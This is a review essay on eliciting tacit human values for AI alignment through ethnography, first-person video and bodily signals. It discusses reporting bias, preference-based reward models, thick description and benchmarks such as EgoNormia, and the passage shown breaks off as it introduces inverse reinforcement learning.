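# Non-textual methods for eliciting tacit human values for AI

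## What written text leaves out and what an elicitation method must recover

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their information about people from writing. Developers first train a model to continue a large body of text. They then adjust it to behave as people would want, using judgements of its answers from people and, increasingly, from other models. Research on this second step is called value alignment. But people write down only some of what they care about, and several disciplines have their own ways of finding out the rest. Anthropologists live alongside people and take notes. Roboticists film people at work or fit them with sensors. Psychologists send questions to people's phones during the day, interviewers go back over particular episodes with people, and political scientists bring groups together to debate a question. These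 are all forms of elicitation, meaning any procedure that gets evidence of a person's values from that person by asking, watching or measuring.

### Reporting bias and tacit values

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen or matter and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, though people are surely not late fifteen times as often as they are punctual. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed".

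Their explanation has two parts. First, speakers follow what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they skip what the listener already knows. Second, speakers talk about what interests people. Values are a less simple case than breathing, because Gordon and Van Durme also suggest that people report what they value even when it is unsurprising. An account of a Californian forest fire will give the homes and lives lost but leave out the chipmunks. Writing therefore holds plenty of evidence about what people prize, mourn and quarrel over, but little about values that everyone present is already honouring, because mentioning them would tell no one anything new.

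A tacit value is something a person cares about and acts on but does not normally put into words. For example, visitors to a house where a baby is asleep lower their voices at the door, and few could remember deciding to.

This invented case is simple enough to try each method on. A man of fifty-five visits his mother, who is eighty-three, on a Sunday. She is making soup. She peels and cuts slowly, stops to look for the good knife, and takes most of an hour over work that he could do in ten minutes. He is hungry, but he stays at the kitchen table and talks with her. When the pot is full, he carries it to the stove and sits down again. Neither of them ever mentions any of this. He cares about something like her still being the one who cooks, but he has never put it that way. The only written trace of the afternoon, if there is one, will be the caption "Mum's soup!" on a photograph.

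Text does reveal some things it doesn't state. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a sentence such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Text reveals unstated values in much the same way, mostly through complaints. For example, "he practically snatched the knife out of her hand" makes sense only to readers who think a son shouldn't do that. Models may well learn some unstated values from clues like these, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that they overcome reporting bias "to some extent" for facts about the world. But complaints show when someone got angry, and they give little idea of how long a hungry man will wait while someone peels carrots, or why.

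### Three reasons a value goes unwritten

The son's restraint could be missing from text because it is too obvious to mention, because it is hard to put into words, or because the people who hold the value write little. Each of these causes needs its own remedy.

If a value is too obvious to mention, the remedy is to ask about it directly. The best evidence that asking works comes from photo captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) investigated why models that handle images and text together did badly at counting, at negation, and at judging positions and what comes before or after an event. They found that captions seldom mention these things. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a web collection of billions of captioned images, contained a real spatial relation. They then had crowdworkers caption the same 100 photographs under four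 different sets of instructions. When the instructions asked for negation and for what came before or after, 52% of captions included the first and 44% the second, compared with 2% for each under a standard instruction. Kamath and colleagues infer that the missing information was not hard to express, since changing the instructions brought it out, and this inference bears on unstated values as well.

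Some of their other results are less encouraging. Instructions that asked for counts and positions brought out almost nothing about time, and longer captions gave more of what people already tended to mention. So asking works when the person asking already suspects what is missing, a condition that is hard to meet for tacit values. Adding more writers did not help either. A model also trained on captions translated from other languages scored lower than its English-only counterpart on three of the four skills, which fits the idea that speakers of every language leave the same things out.

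The title claims more than the evidence now supports. All the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and four of them already scored above 95% on positions, though perhaps because their developers had deliberately collected suitable data. The finding about what people omit does not depend on the models, but it concerns facts rather than values. A caption can follow instructions by noting that there are no parrots, which nobody cares about. Asking people for their values could likewise produce answers that satisfy the request without recording anything they care about.

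Other text can also supply what writers leave out because it seems obvious. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) starts from the idea that writers spell out for children what adults take for granted, such as that cars have wheels. Something similar may hold for values, since people say "Let Granny do it herself" to a six-year-old but hardly ever to an adult.

A value that is hard to put into words needs different treatment. The son knows when to get up for the pot, perhaps from something in her shoulders, but he may be unable to say how he knows. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) describes tacit knowledge as what a person gains through experience and often finds difficult to communicate. His timing is an example. More pointed questions may make matters worse, because someone pressed for a reason can usually give one,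 whether or not it was why he acted. It is better to watch him, measure something, or patiently help him go back through that one moment.

The value at stake in the kitchen is at least as much the mother's as her son's, and she has never posted a word online. If her son wrote about the afternoon, he would describe what he saw from the table. To learn her view, somebody has to find and recruit her, whatever method they use afterwards.

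It is hard to say how much the absence of writing by people like her distorts training data. Arzberger and colleagues cite figures for the people whom developers pay to judge model outputs. Half of the workers in one OpenAI project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, half were between 25 and 34, and 68% of Anthropic's evaluators were white. These figures are indirect evidence at best, because they describe raters rather than the people who write web text. But they suggest that the rating stage is unlikely to include the people missing from the text.

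### Values and preferences

What alignment research mostly collects is preferences. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs by how much people are estimated to value them, and they train the language model towards high scores. In a common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

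$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give an even chance, and the probability approaches one as A's score pulls ahead. No term in the formula stands for the rater's reason, or for what was going on around the rater at the time.

A value is what a person cares about, and it gives rise to different preferences, or rankings of options, in different circumstances. Economists infer what they call revealed preferences from people's choices. An observer in the doorway would infer that the son prefers to sit down while his mother works, but a man who couldn't be bothered to help would show the same preference. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives further reasons why choices may not reflect values: people act under constraint, trade one value off against another, or adapt their wishes to what they can get. The mother, for example,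 might have got used to other people taking over and tell a visitor that she doesn't mind who cooks.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how alignment research treats values. They started from four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 others from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that treated values as a central concern. Two annotators scored each paper on a list of questions. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 90% treated values as measurable. 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 9% used principles as the basis. 91% did not specify which group's values a system should follow.

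These percentages should be treated with caution. One of the four starting papers introduced deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, and two others apply that technique to language models, so a sample of papers that cite them was bound to include many about preferences. The annotators also often disagreed. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account of values was "thick", meaning that it includes the social setting that gives an action its sense. That is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the finding that only 3% of papers were thick barely counts as a measurement. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their survey is objective. Agreement on the preferences question was better, at about 86%. It seems safe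 to say that most papers in the preference-learning literature up to 2024 did not define values.

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, looked for signs that models handle unstated values badly in small decisions where the instructions named no value. Six models did 30 tasks a hundred times each, and 100 crowdworkers in the United States did the same tasks once. On 21 of the tasks, all six models differed significantly from the crowdworkers. For instance, three-quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, which most of the models rarely did.

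The models are old, and the shoppers were answering a survey with none of their own money at stake. A difference of this sort also doesn't show what caused it. GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10% on a restaurant bill where people tipped nearly 20%, but Americans write so much about tipping that missing text is very unlikely to be the explanation.

### Values in situations

Arzberger and colleagues take the complaint about preferences further in their paper for the 2024 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They argue that a value gets its concrete content from the situation in which somebody acts on it, and they call values understood this way "situated values". People may agree on a value but differ over what it means, which actions would serve it, and how it ranks against other values. The same son, with the same regard for his mother, leaves the carrots to her and carries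 the pot himself, but would make the soup if she had a fever.

Their main example shows how RLHF loses this context. A rater asks a model for advice on stress and receives two answers, one offering practical strategies and the other sympathy. She is acutely stressed at the time and picks the sympathetic one. The model learns to favour sympathetic answers in general, so later users who want practical help get less of it. The proposed remedy is "situated annotation", in which developers collect each judgement together with the situation of the person judging and the value behind it, from paid raters before release and from users afterwards.

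This is a perspective paper, and it reports no experiment showing that situated annotation improves a model. Arzberger and colleagues define a situation as the user, the AI system and the context, and they allow that the factors involved are close to infinite in number. This leaves a hard problem unsolved, because a form cannot ask about every factor. Someone has to choose which ones to include, and the caption experiment suggests that people will then supply those factors and few others. Much of the practical difficulty with tacit values comes from a trade-off they acknowledge: some of the better techniques for drawing values out, such as interviews built around photographs, produce material that is hard for machines to read and hard to collect in bulk.

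### From a situation to a model

Every method, whatever its discipline, follows the same steps. It begins with a situation, here the kitchen on a Sunday. The person responds, perhaps with an action, an answer or a change in heart rate. A researcher or a device records the response as field notes, video, sensor data, ratings, a transcript or a group statement. Someone then encodes the record in a form a computer can learn from, such as labels, pairs of better and worse answers, or a short list of principles. Finally, developers use the encoded material to train or test a model.

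The value can be lost at each link. A camera above the stove would record the son carrying the pot but not his hunger. An annotator who summarized the footage as "son helps mother with cooking" would describe only the two minutes in which he helped, omitting the hour in which he held back.

The word "non-textual" describes where the evidence comes from, but many of the records become text before they reach the model. Interviews become transcripts, field notes are prose from the start, and an annotator may turn a video into a written description. This matters because, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) explains, a written principle such as "be helpful, harmless, and honest" has no internal structure to settle what helpfulness involves or how it relates to harm. A month of careful observation summarized in one such line would have the same problem. If there is a gain, it comes from writing down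 what would otherwise have gone unwritten, with enough of the situation included for it to make sense.

Fluent output from the finished model does not prove such a gain. *TUX* (2026), which proposes an index of tacit understanding between a person and an AI system, warns that a system can produce polished work and still miss the user's implicit values or expectations.

Three questions apply to every elicitation method. The first is which values it captures that writing leaves out, and whether they were missing because they were obvious, hard to express, or held by people who seldom write. The second is how much money and time it takes, and how much it intrudes on participants. The third is what bias it adds, since someone who knows he is being filmed at the kitchen table may act more patiently than usual.

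## Ethnography and thick description

Ethnographers study how people live by spending a long time among them. Their central technique, participant observation, means joining in daily life and keeping a written record of it. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) credits the technique to Bronisław Malinowski, who worked in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea from 1915 to 1918.

Ethnography has a great advantage over surveys in studying tacit values, because an ethnographer does not need to know beforehand what to ask. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) points out that fixed questions, such as those in the World Values Survey, mostly elicit abstract attitudes and give little evidence of how people interpret and balance their values in particular situations. Such a question would not distinguish the son waiting for his soup from a son who grabbed the knife,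 since both would tick "very important" beside "respect for parents".

None of the AI research described below included long fieldwork. Some researchers ran workshops, held short interviews or collected recordings, and others only borrowed anthropology's vocabulary.

### From the first visit to the field notes

Suppose an anthropologist studying how adult children look after ageing parents wants to spend her Sundays in the kitchen of a mother and her son. To get access, she needs a neighbour or a district nurse to vouch for her, and both mother and son have to agree. A family that meets her through the nurse will expect to talk about health. Families who quarrel will probably turn her down.

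The anthropologist then keeps coming back for months. On the first Sunday the mother serves a roast and won't let her help. By the tenth, the mother is serving soup again and the anthropologist is laying the table. One week the mother has a fever, and the son cooks without any fuss. Another week his sister visits and takes over the chopping, and the mother goes quiet. By comparing such days, the anthropologist can work out what the son's restraint depends on, which she could not learn from a single afternoon.

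The ethnographer writes her notes the same evening, before she starts to remember events as neater than they were. A useful note might record that a mother couldn't find the good knife, and that her son half rose from his chair and sat down again. That movement is better evidence of restraint than anything he is likely to say, since he would not have started to get up if he couldn't be bothered to help.

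The anthropologist often learns more from her mistakes than from her questions. One Sunday she picks up a carrot to help, and the son says "Leave it, she's got it", more sharply than he meant to. He has probably never said it before, because everyone else who sits in that kitchen already knows the rule. A breach can expose a rule even when nobody comments on it. Nothing showed that the chopping mattered to the mother until the sister took the knife and the mother fell silent.

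A correction shows that a rule exists, but little about why people follow it or where it stops applying. "She's got it" could come from respect or from fear of a scene. The anthropologist can ask him about it afterwards and wait for the next occasion. But she can't keep making the same mistake, and making one on purpose in somebody's home would be unkind.

### Winks and twitches

An ethnographer still has to interpret her notes. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) is anthropology's best-known account of how to do this. Geertz took the term "thick description" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, along with Ryle's example of two boys who each rapidly close the right eye. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record the same movement for both.

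In Geertz's example, a boy who winks acts deliberately, addresses someone in particular, sends a particular message, follows a shared code, and does so without the rest of the company knowing. Another boy might close his eye to make fun of the wink, or practise doing so alone beforehand. A thin description reports only a closing eyelid in every case, whereas a thick description includes what the movement means to the people involved. A long description is still thin if it covers only the muscles of the eyelid.

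Geertz adds, following Ryle, that where a code for winking exists, closing the eye on purpose is the wink, not a separate act that comes before it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to record behaviour in one column of a dataset and fill in the meaning later, because an observer who doesn't know the code may never notice that there was anything to record.

The wink is also easier to interpret than most tacit values, because it is a deliberate signal in a shared code. The son is not signalling to anyone, and he may prefer that his mother doesn't notice. Sitting at a kitchen table is not an established sign of respect. The anthropologist has to base her interpretation on the half-movement, the fever and the sister's visit, and someone else could interpret the same notes differently. Geertz compared ethnography to reading a manuscript that is foreign, faded and full of gaps.

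Finally the anthropologist takes her interpretation back to the family. The mother laughs and says her son has always been lazy. The son likes the anthropologist's version and agrees at once. Neither answer settles whether the interpretation is right, though the mother's suggests that she has never noticed him holding back. The check can also do harm, because their Sundays may become awkward if the mother comes to believe that he has been humouring her all these years.

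### Thick evaluations

Researchers have proposed three uses for ethnography in AI: evaluating model outputs, providing training material, and questioning the assumptions of alignment research. The first has the most evidence. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to judge AI-generated images of their own cultures.

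Local research partners recruited the participants and advised on which social differences mattered in each country. Each participant wrote prompts that combined an identity with a landmark or event, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. Qadri and colleagues generated the images, and each participant commented alone on their own set, saying whether each image was a good representation. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. Participants then met for about four hours to compare their judgements and try new prompts, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and online in India. The researchers transcribed the discussions, translated them where necessary, and sorted what people had said into themes.

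They arrived at five dimensions. Only incorrectness concerned facts that an outsider could easily check, such as the shape of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower. Missingness meant the absence of things people expected, as when a Sri Lankan participant noted that no image of an island showed a beach. Specificity was about whether a detail belonged to the participant's own group, for instance whether a sari was Marathi or northern. Coherence was about whether the things and people in an image went together. Connotation was what an image implied, as when Pakistani participants saw a Western stereotype in a set of images where every man had a beard.

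The complaints about coherence resemble the way people correct a newcomer. One image showed people boating at a gurudwara, a Sikh place of worship, and an Indian participant objected that "this is never done". A Pakistani participant objected to women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, where women go to protest. A questionnaire would have been very unlikely to ask about either. Generated images seem to be an easy way to produce breaches of norms without anyone having to offend a host. But they expose only the norms they happen to break, and only where the breach is visible. An image of a man sitting at a table while his mother cooks, for example, would probably draw no comment.

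Participants also struggled to explain their objections. Three could only say that "there's a vibe". The workshops could therefore detect some tacit knowledge, but could not always put it into words a developer could use.

The study shows that people judge images of their own lives by much more than accuracy. It doesn't show that these judgements improve a model, and Qadri and colleagues leave open how developers should use them. They also don't claim that the five dimensions hold elsewhere. The researchers learned what people say about pictures in an afternoon's discussion, but they did no long fieldwork and didn't observe how people behave at home.

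In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) apply thick description to language models. Their position paper calls for ethnographic evaluation but doesn't carry any out. They object that developers gather ever more "cultural data" without saying what a culturally aligned answer would look like, which in effect leaves that to the model. They argue that culture has more detail at every scale, so no amount of data will cover it, and that developers should pick a limited context and aim to serve that.

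They set three necessary conditions. The model must represent the chosen context well enough for its intended use. It must be able to produce "thick outputs", answers that reflect cultural meaning as well as correct facts. Each answer must also respond to the context and intent that the user's prompt expresses or implies. For example, the son might type, "Mum takes an hour to chop the vegetables. How can we speed it up?" Suggesting a food processor would be correct, but a thick answer might raise the possibility that she enjoys the hour, which would happen only if the model responds to "Mum" and "we".

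The third condition implies that a model can be culturally aligned only in a particular exchange, not in general. Orlowski and colleagues conclude that a score of 90% on a benchmark is poor evidence of cultural understanding. They recommend feedback from varied groups of users and ethnographic study of how people use AI in real settings. These recommendations seem reasonable, but they offer no way to tell when a representation is good enough or an answer thick enough. A fluent model can add cultural detail to any answer, including one that gets the meaning wrong.

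Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, tried to quantify thickness. They had ten models judge whether the behaviour was acceptable in each of 1,000 social situations from each of four datasets. In the thin version, a model answered yes or no. In the thick version, it also gave an explanation of two to four sentences, which GPT-5 scored between 0 and 1. The two versions produced 80,000 responses in total.

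The models' explanations were often weak. They scored between 0.40 and 0.55 on how much of the relevant cultural rule they covered, and between 0.39 and 0.58 on whether they used the norms of the particular ethnic, religious or regional group. They did better at interpreting symbols, scoring between 0.54 and 0.79. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current systems perform.

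Vo and Koyejo conclude that thin tests overestimate cultural competence, but their results are mixed. When every case counted equally, models scored higher in the thin version on most of the datasets. On a measure that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones, they scored higher in the thick version, averaging 0.74 against 0.67 in the thin one.

A more serious problem is that the dimensions changed between the workshops and the benchmark. For participants in South Asia, coherence meant that people in that place would really behave that way, whereas in CURE it means that an explanation is logically structured and mentions the persona, situation and norm. Coverage requires a reference rule for comparison, although Qadri and colleagues had concluded that such judgements have no single correct answer.

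Three trained annotators rated 400 responses, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-5's (correlations of 0.72 to 0.81). But one dataset alone spans 145 countries, so the annotators were outsiders to nearly every culture they judged. The workshop participants specifically warned against relying on outsiders. CURE is useful for measuring how well a model explains a norm that somebody has already written down, but it involves no fieldwork and can't discover tacit values.

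### Field notes and village recordings as training material

Ethnography could also supply text to train on. Models have probably learned from some published ethnographies already, but others require a licence. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) drew its texts from eHRAF World Cultures, a database that requires an institutional licence, and could not share them.

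Collecting examples from newspapers takes much less work than ethnography. *LKValues* (2026) presents a dataset of 73,068 entries in English and Sinhala for teaching models 40 Sri Lankan values. Each entry describes a situation drawn from English-language Sri Lankan news, labels the value at stake and briefly explains the connection. An ethnographer could never produce so many entries, but news has the same reporting bias as other writing and leaves out small everyday acts, such as a son letting his mother finish the carrots.

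Recording speech can include people who write little. In *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) propose Culture Sensing, which starts from unscripted talk in rural communities in Karnataka, India. Speech-recognition software turns the recordings into searchable text, and researchers compare how villagers use words with how mainstream sources use them.

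The team has built two applications. One finds keywords in recordings from a community radio station, despite dialect and background noise. The other uses recordings about growing sandalwood to answer questions, giving a summary and playing the pieces of audio that the answer came from. Keeping the audio matters because people convey meaning through more than words. CASTAC's *Automating Language, Losing Relationality* (2026), an anthropological essay on African-language AI, describes a grandmother who pauses before answering a child. Her meaning lies partly in the pause, her tone and their shared history, and a transcript would lose most of that.

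Neither application changes how a language model behaves, so they show only that such an archive is feasible. They also address only one of the reasons values go unwritten. Farmers discussing sandalwood with their neighbours use words and ideas that seldom reach the web, but they have no reason to mention what every neighbour knows. That knowledge might come out when someone corrects a newcomer, but the recordings include no newcomer unless the person recording stays long enough to become one.

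### Anthropology as a critique of alignment

Schmer-Galunder's review uses seven anthropological concepts, including thick description, to question the framing of alignment research. She reports no fieldwork of her own. She thinks alignment researchers assume that they can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value makes a good target for optimization.

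She counters the first assumption with Geertz's account of cockfighting in Bali, where men staked large sums on a single fight. The bets looked irrational as a way of making money, but Geertz argued that the men were showing loyalty to their allies and saving face. An algorithm that learned preferences from the bets alone might infer that the men were fond of gambling.

She also draws on the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who argued that people must wait before reciprocating a gift, because an immediate return would turn it into a trade. The son's restraint may depend on silence in a similar way. Making some tacit values explicit may therefore destroy them, which would be a problem for every method of elicitation.

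Parts of the critique go too far. Geertz also inferred values from behaviour, using conversation, context and time, so his study of the cockfight supports gathering richer evidence and doesn't show that inference is hopeless. Schmer-Galunder says that a friendship pursued for its usefulness is no longer a friendship, and that optimization undermines such things. This is convincing about friends, but it less clearly applies to a system trained to leave other people's friendships alone. Developers who accept all her objections still have to train a model towards something, and she offers what she calls a reorientation but no roadmap.

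Anthropologists can also study the models themselves. In *Toward cultural interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan propose examining how language models internally represent relationships between language and culture, partly to help developers serve speakers with different styles.

### What fieldwork costs

Schmer-Galunder says fieldwork usually takes one to three years and calls it impractical as a basis for alignment. Placing one ethnographer at one site in each of the three countries that Qadri and colleagues covered would take 36 to 108 researcher-months, before writing up. Their workshops, by comparison, took roughly 150 hours of participants' time.

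One site would hardly represent a country either. In the Pakistani workshop, a participant from Skardu described ten days of celebrations for the holiday Nauroz, with egg-cracking contests. Another participant had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. The findings also go out of date. An Indian participant remembered a mother and grandmother who covered their heads, and said that no woman in the villages does so now.

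Ethnographers' salaries would be small compared with the cost of training a large model. Time is a bigger constraint, because developers replace a model long before a three-year study ends. Fieldwork is also the most intrusive way to learn about a family, who give up their privacy every Sunday for a year. It makes most sense in a few places where other methods have already produced puzzling results.

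### Bias, refusal and control of the record

The anthropologist's own expectations shape everything she learns. She may see an old woman defending her independence if her own family prized it, or a lazy son if she grew up in a family where children wait on their parents. Such misreadings have done widespread harm. According to Schmer-Galunder, anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely to serve colonial administration, sorting peoples into categories that suited outside authorities.

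She also depends on people who are willing to talk. The partners in the South Asian study recruited from institutions' mailing lists, earlier participants and their own professional networks, which was sensible but would never have reached the mother. People who do take part may put on a show, like the roast on the first Sunday. A Pakistani participant observed that officials and ambassadors would want flattering images of the country, while the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles left in. Months of visits help because few people can keep up a performance that long, but a camera crew's visit or a four-hour workshop is too short for this.

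Some communities don't want outsiders to have their records. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded and annotated over 300 hours of speech in the Māori language, and then had to fend off companies that wanted it for their own datasets. It later adopted a rule, quoted by DeWitt Prat et al. (2024), that any project must directly benefit the Māori people and that whatever anyone creates with Māori data belongs to them. Copyright law gives much weaker protection. The *LKValues* team relied on its exceptions for non-commercial text mining, which concern the rights of newspapers and give the people in the stories no say.

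The usual reply to these worries is that researchers should write reflexive notes on how their own background may have affected what they saw, and should give communities control over the work. DeWitt Prat et al. (EPIC 2024, an industry ethnography conference) include both in a framework for studying language models in Africa, along with informed consent, rules on who governs the data, and local research partners. They call the framework ethnographic, though their evidence comes from 90-minute laboratory interviews with 35 people in three cities and a survey of 27 African researchers. Those studies informed the framework, so they can't be used to test it.

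Reflexive notes help most with biases that the observer knows about. An anthropologist can write that she comes from a family where children wait on their parents, and her readers can allow for it. But she also has tacit values, so she will tend to omit the assumptions that matter most. A second fieldworker from a different background would be a better safeguard but would double the cost. The notes are also useless to a developer who reduces the study to pairs of better and worse answers.

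One of DeWitt Prat et al.'s own studies shows that local involvement can fall short. To test an online platform with young isiZulu speakers in Johannesburg, the team had professional translators write and check the text. They also worked with local moderators, linguists and a Zulu expert who had once held a senior government post in cultural preservation and who lost sleep over getting it right. Participants still found some of the language outdated or strange. The experts were apparently a different kind of insider from the users.

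Community control runs into the same difficulty, because somebody has to speak for the community. In the Pakistani workshop, one woman who liked to wear crop tops still wanted images of traditional dress, saying they represented the culture better than images of a small minority of women would. Another participant wanted at least one image in four to show a woman from "a modern society". Giving the group control would not have settled whose preference to follow.

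The reply is much stronger on ownership. A rule like Te Hiku Media's achieves its purpose of letting people decide who profits from their words and refuse if they wish. It also makes the record less complete, since people are most likely to withhold what is private or sacred. The mother might happily let the anthropologist publish her recipe but ask her to leave out everything about her son.

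## Video, demonstrations and bodily signals

Cameras and electrode caps can record things that an ethnographer's notes leave out because nobody noticed them at the time, and the people being recorded don't have to speak. Engineers have used such recordings to test how well models judge proper behaviour, to infer people's goals from their actions, and to reward robots according to an observer's brain activity.

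### Values in the body

One proposal from evolutionary psychology is that AI systems should serve the body's values as well as the ones people state. The organs that keep blood sugar steady have goals in the same thin sense as a thermostat, which keeps a room near a set temperature without feeling anything. People know almost nothing about these goals, so a system that learned only from what people say and choose would miss them.

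The argument is most persuasive about physical contact. A martial artist might tell a robot sparring partner not to hold back. She is exaggerating, and she couldn't say how much force her elbow can take before it breaks. The robot needs a detailed model of her joints, which it couldn't get by talking to her. But she values an unbroken elbow and would say so if asked. She lacks knowledge of her own physiology, which is a different problem from having a value she has never put into words.

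The proposal runs into trouble when bodily signals conflict with what a person wants. If a teenager with anorexia refuses food while her heartbeat becomes dangerously irregular, most people would want a system to put her physical safety ahead of her refusal. But most would want it to respect a signed directive refusing further treatment from a patient who is dying in pain, even though his heart is still beating. Bodily readings alone can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to decide on other grounds when to act on them. Evolution doesn't help much either, since it gave people a craving for sugar as well as a need for vegetables.

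These objections don't refute the more modest claim that bodies carry evidence of what people care about. The son's half-movement out of his chair is such evidence, and he would never think to report it. Engineers who work with video, demonstrations and brain signals need only this claim to be true.

### Norms in first-person video

Egocentric video comes from a camera worn by the person acting, usually on the head. The best-known collection is Ego4D, which holds over 3,000 hours of daily life filmed by volunteers in nine countries. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) uses this footage to test whether models know what the wearer should do next. It focuses on physical social norms, the shared expectations about how to behave around other people in a shared space, and especially on cases where these norms conflict. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so helping him conflicts with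 keeping a safe distance.

The researchers built the questions in four steps. They first sampled short clips, aiming for as many combinations of setting and activity as possible. A model that handles images and text then wrote one appropriate action for each clip, with a justification, and three wrong but plausible ones, made by changing details of the situation. The fifth option was "None." Language models next removed options that made no sense and questions that a model could answer without seeing the video. Finally, two people checked every remaining question, corrected the best answer where necessary, and marked which other actions were also sensible. The researchers settled disagreements themselves. They rejected 58.3% of the initial samples and ended up with 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos.

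People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, and always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3%. Rezaei and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed over 70% of the errors to poor judgement about norms and under 25% to misperceiving the scene.

The source material is video, but the labels are sentences that a model drafted and people approved. All the annotators were from the United States, and nobody asked the camera wearers what they had cared about at the time. Like ethnographers, the annotators were interpreting someone else's behaviour, but they had a few seconds of film instead of months of visits. The human score is high partly because the procedure aimed for questions on which people agree, so the test probably leaves out values that divide reasonable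 people.

In one comparison, Rezaei and colleagues gave some models a written description of each clip instead of the frames. GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8% with frames to 21.0% with the description, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 45.3% to 30.7%. For most models, the descriptions lost much of what mattered in the clips. This doesn't prove the researchers' claim that there is a fundamental limit on what language can capture, because a small and now old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions, and a better writer might have kept more. One of the stronger reasoning models, o3-mini, reached 41.5% from the same descriptions.

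The labelled clips were somewhat useful as teaching material. GPT-4o's score rose to 49.2% when it received the five most relevant solved examples with each new question, compared with 41.3% with random examples. But the new questions came from the same benchmark, so this doesn't show that the model would behave better in a real kitchen.

### Disputed labels and newer models

*NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers often disagreed with the actions that EgoNormia marks as best. In one clip, the camera wearer is mowing a lawn, and the official answer is to rake up the clippings. The reviewers thought the wearer should keep mowing the strip and deal with the clippings later.

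Li and colleagues therefore dropped the multiple-choice format. Their annotators wrote down what was visible in a clip, then the reasons for acting based on those facts, and then every action that seemed reasonable. Two annotators independently worked on twenty clips. Agreement was 0.81 on the reasonable actions and 0.91 on the reasons, but only 0.61 on which action to choose. People apparently find it easier to agree on which actions are acceptable than on which one to take, and this difference doesn't show up in a test with one right answer.

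They then scored 12 models on how closely their answers matched the annotations. Under the simplest prompt, the models' chosen actions scored between 0.28 and 0.39. Three people who answered for 30 of the clips averaged 0.26. Li and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, and suggest that the models may have been exposed to more kinds of activity than the participants. It seems at least as likely that sensible answers often scored low because the annotators hadn't thought of them. Either way, similarity to one set of written annotations is a poor measure of whether someone knows how to behave.

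Newer models do better on parts of EgoNormia. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took 543 of its questions in which another person is doing something in view, and Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action in 66.9% of them. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 53.7%, which covered the whole benchmark and also required the right justification. The researchers then replaced the answer option "None" with what the other person in the clip was doing. Accuracy dropped to 32.4%, and the model picked the new option more than half the time. Using an action from an unrelated clip instead had little effect, so the model was favoring the action it could see someone doing. In the kitchen example, the most visible action is chopping, so a model with this weakness would have the son pick up a knife.

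More first-person footage may not solve this. Jung and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about ordinary photographs showing several people, in which the model must choose an action available from the camera's position. After they trained five open models on an existing first-person dataset, average accuracy fell from 29.9% to 18.2%, which is around or below chance. Training on questions of the same type as the test helped a good deal. All these models are behind the current frontier, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will learn how to act in a setting by watching enough footage of it.

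Missing text may be part of the problem. *Where Norms and References Collide (2026)* reports that language models were unreliable on everyday situations governed by physical norms unless someone stated the norm, and suggests that few texts describe such situations. *NormAct (2026)* describes one remedy, a model that takes an image and an ordinary goal and names the unspoken norm that applies, which it did correctly 67.3% of the time. But to train it, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each norm in writing and had it write two sentences linking the norm to the picture. A model trained this way can learn to recognize norms that somebody has already stated, but it cannot discover unstated ones, such as that sons in a particular family leave the carrots alone.

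### Goals inferred from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward (a score for outcomes), and the machine searches for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and tries to find the reward that would best explain it, so no one has to say what the right action would have been.

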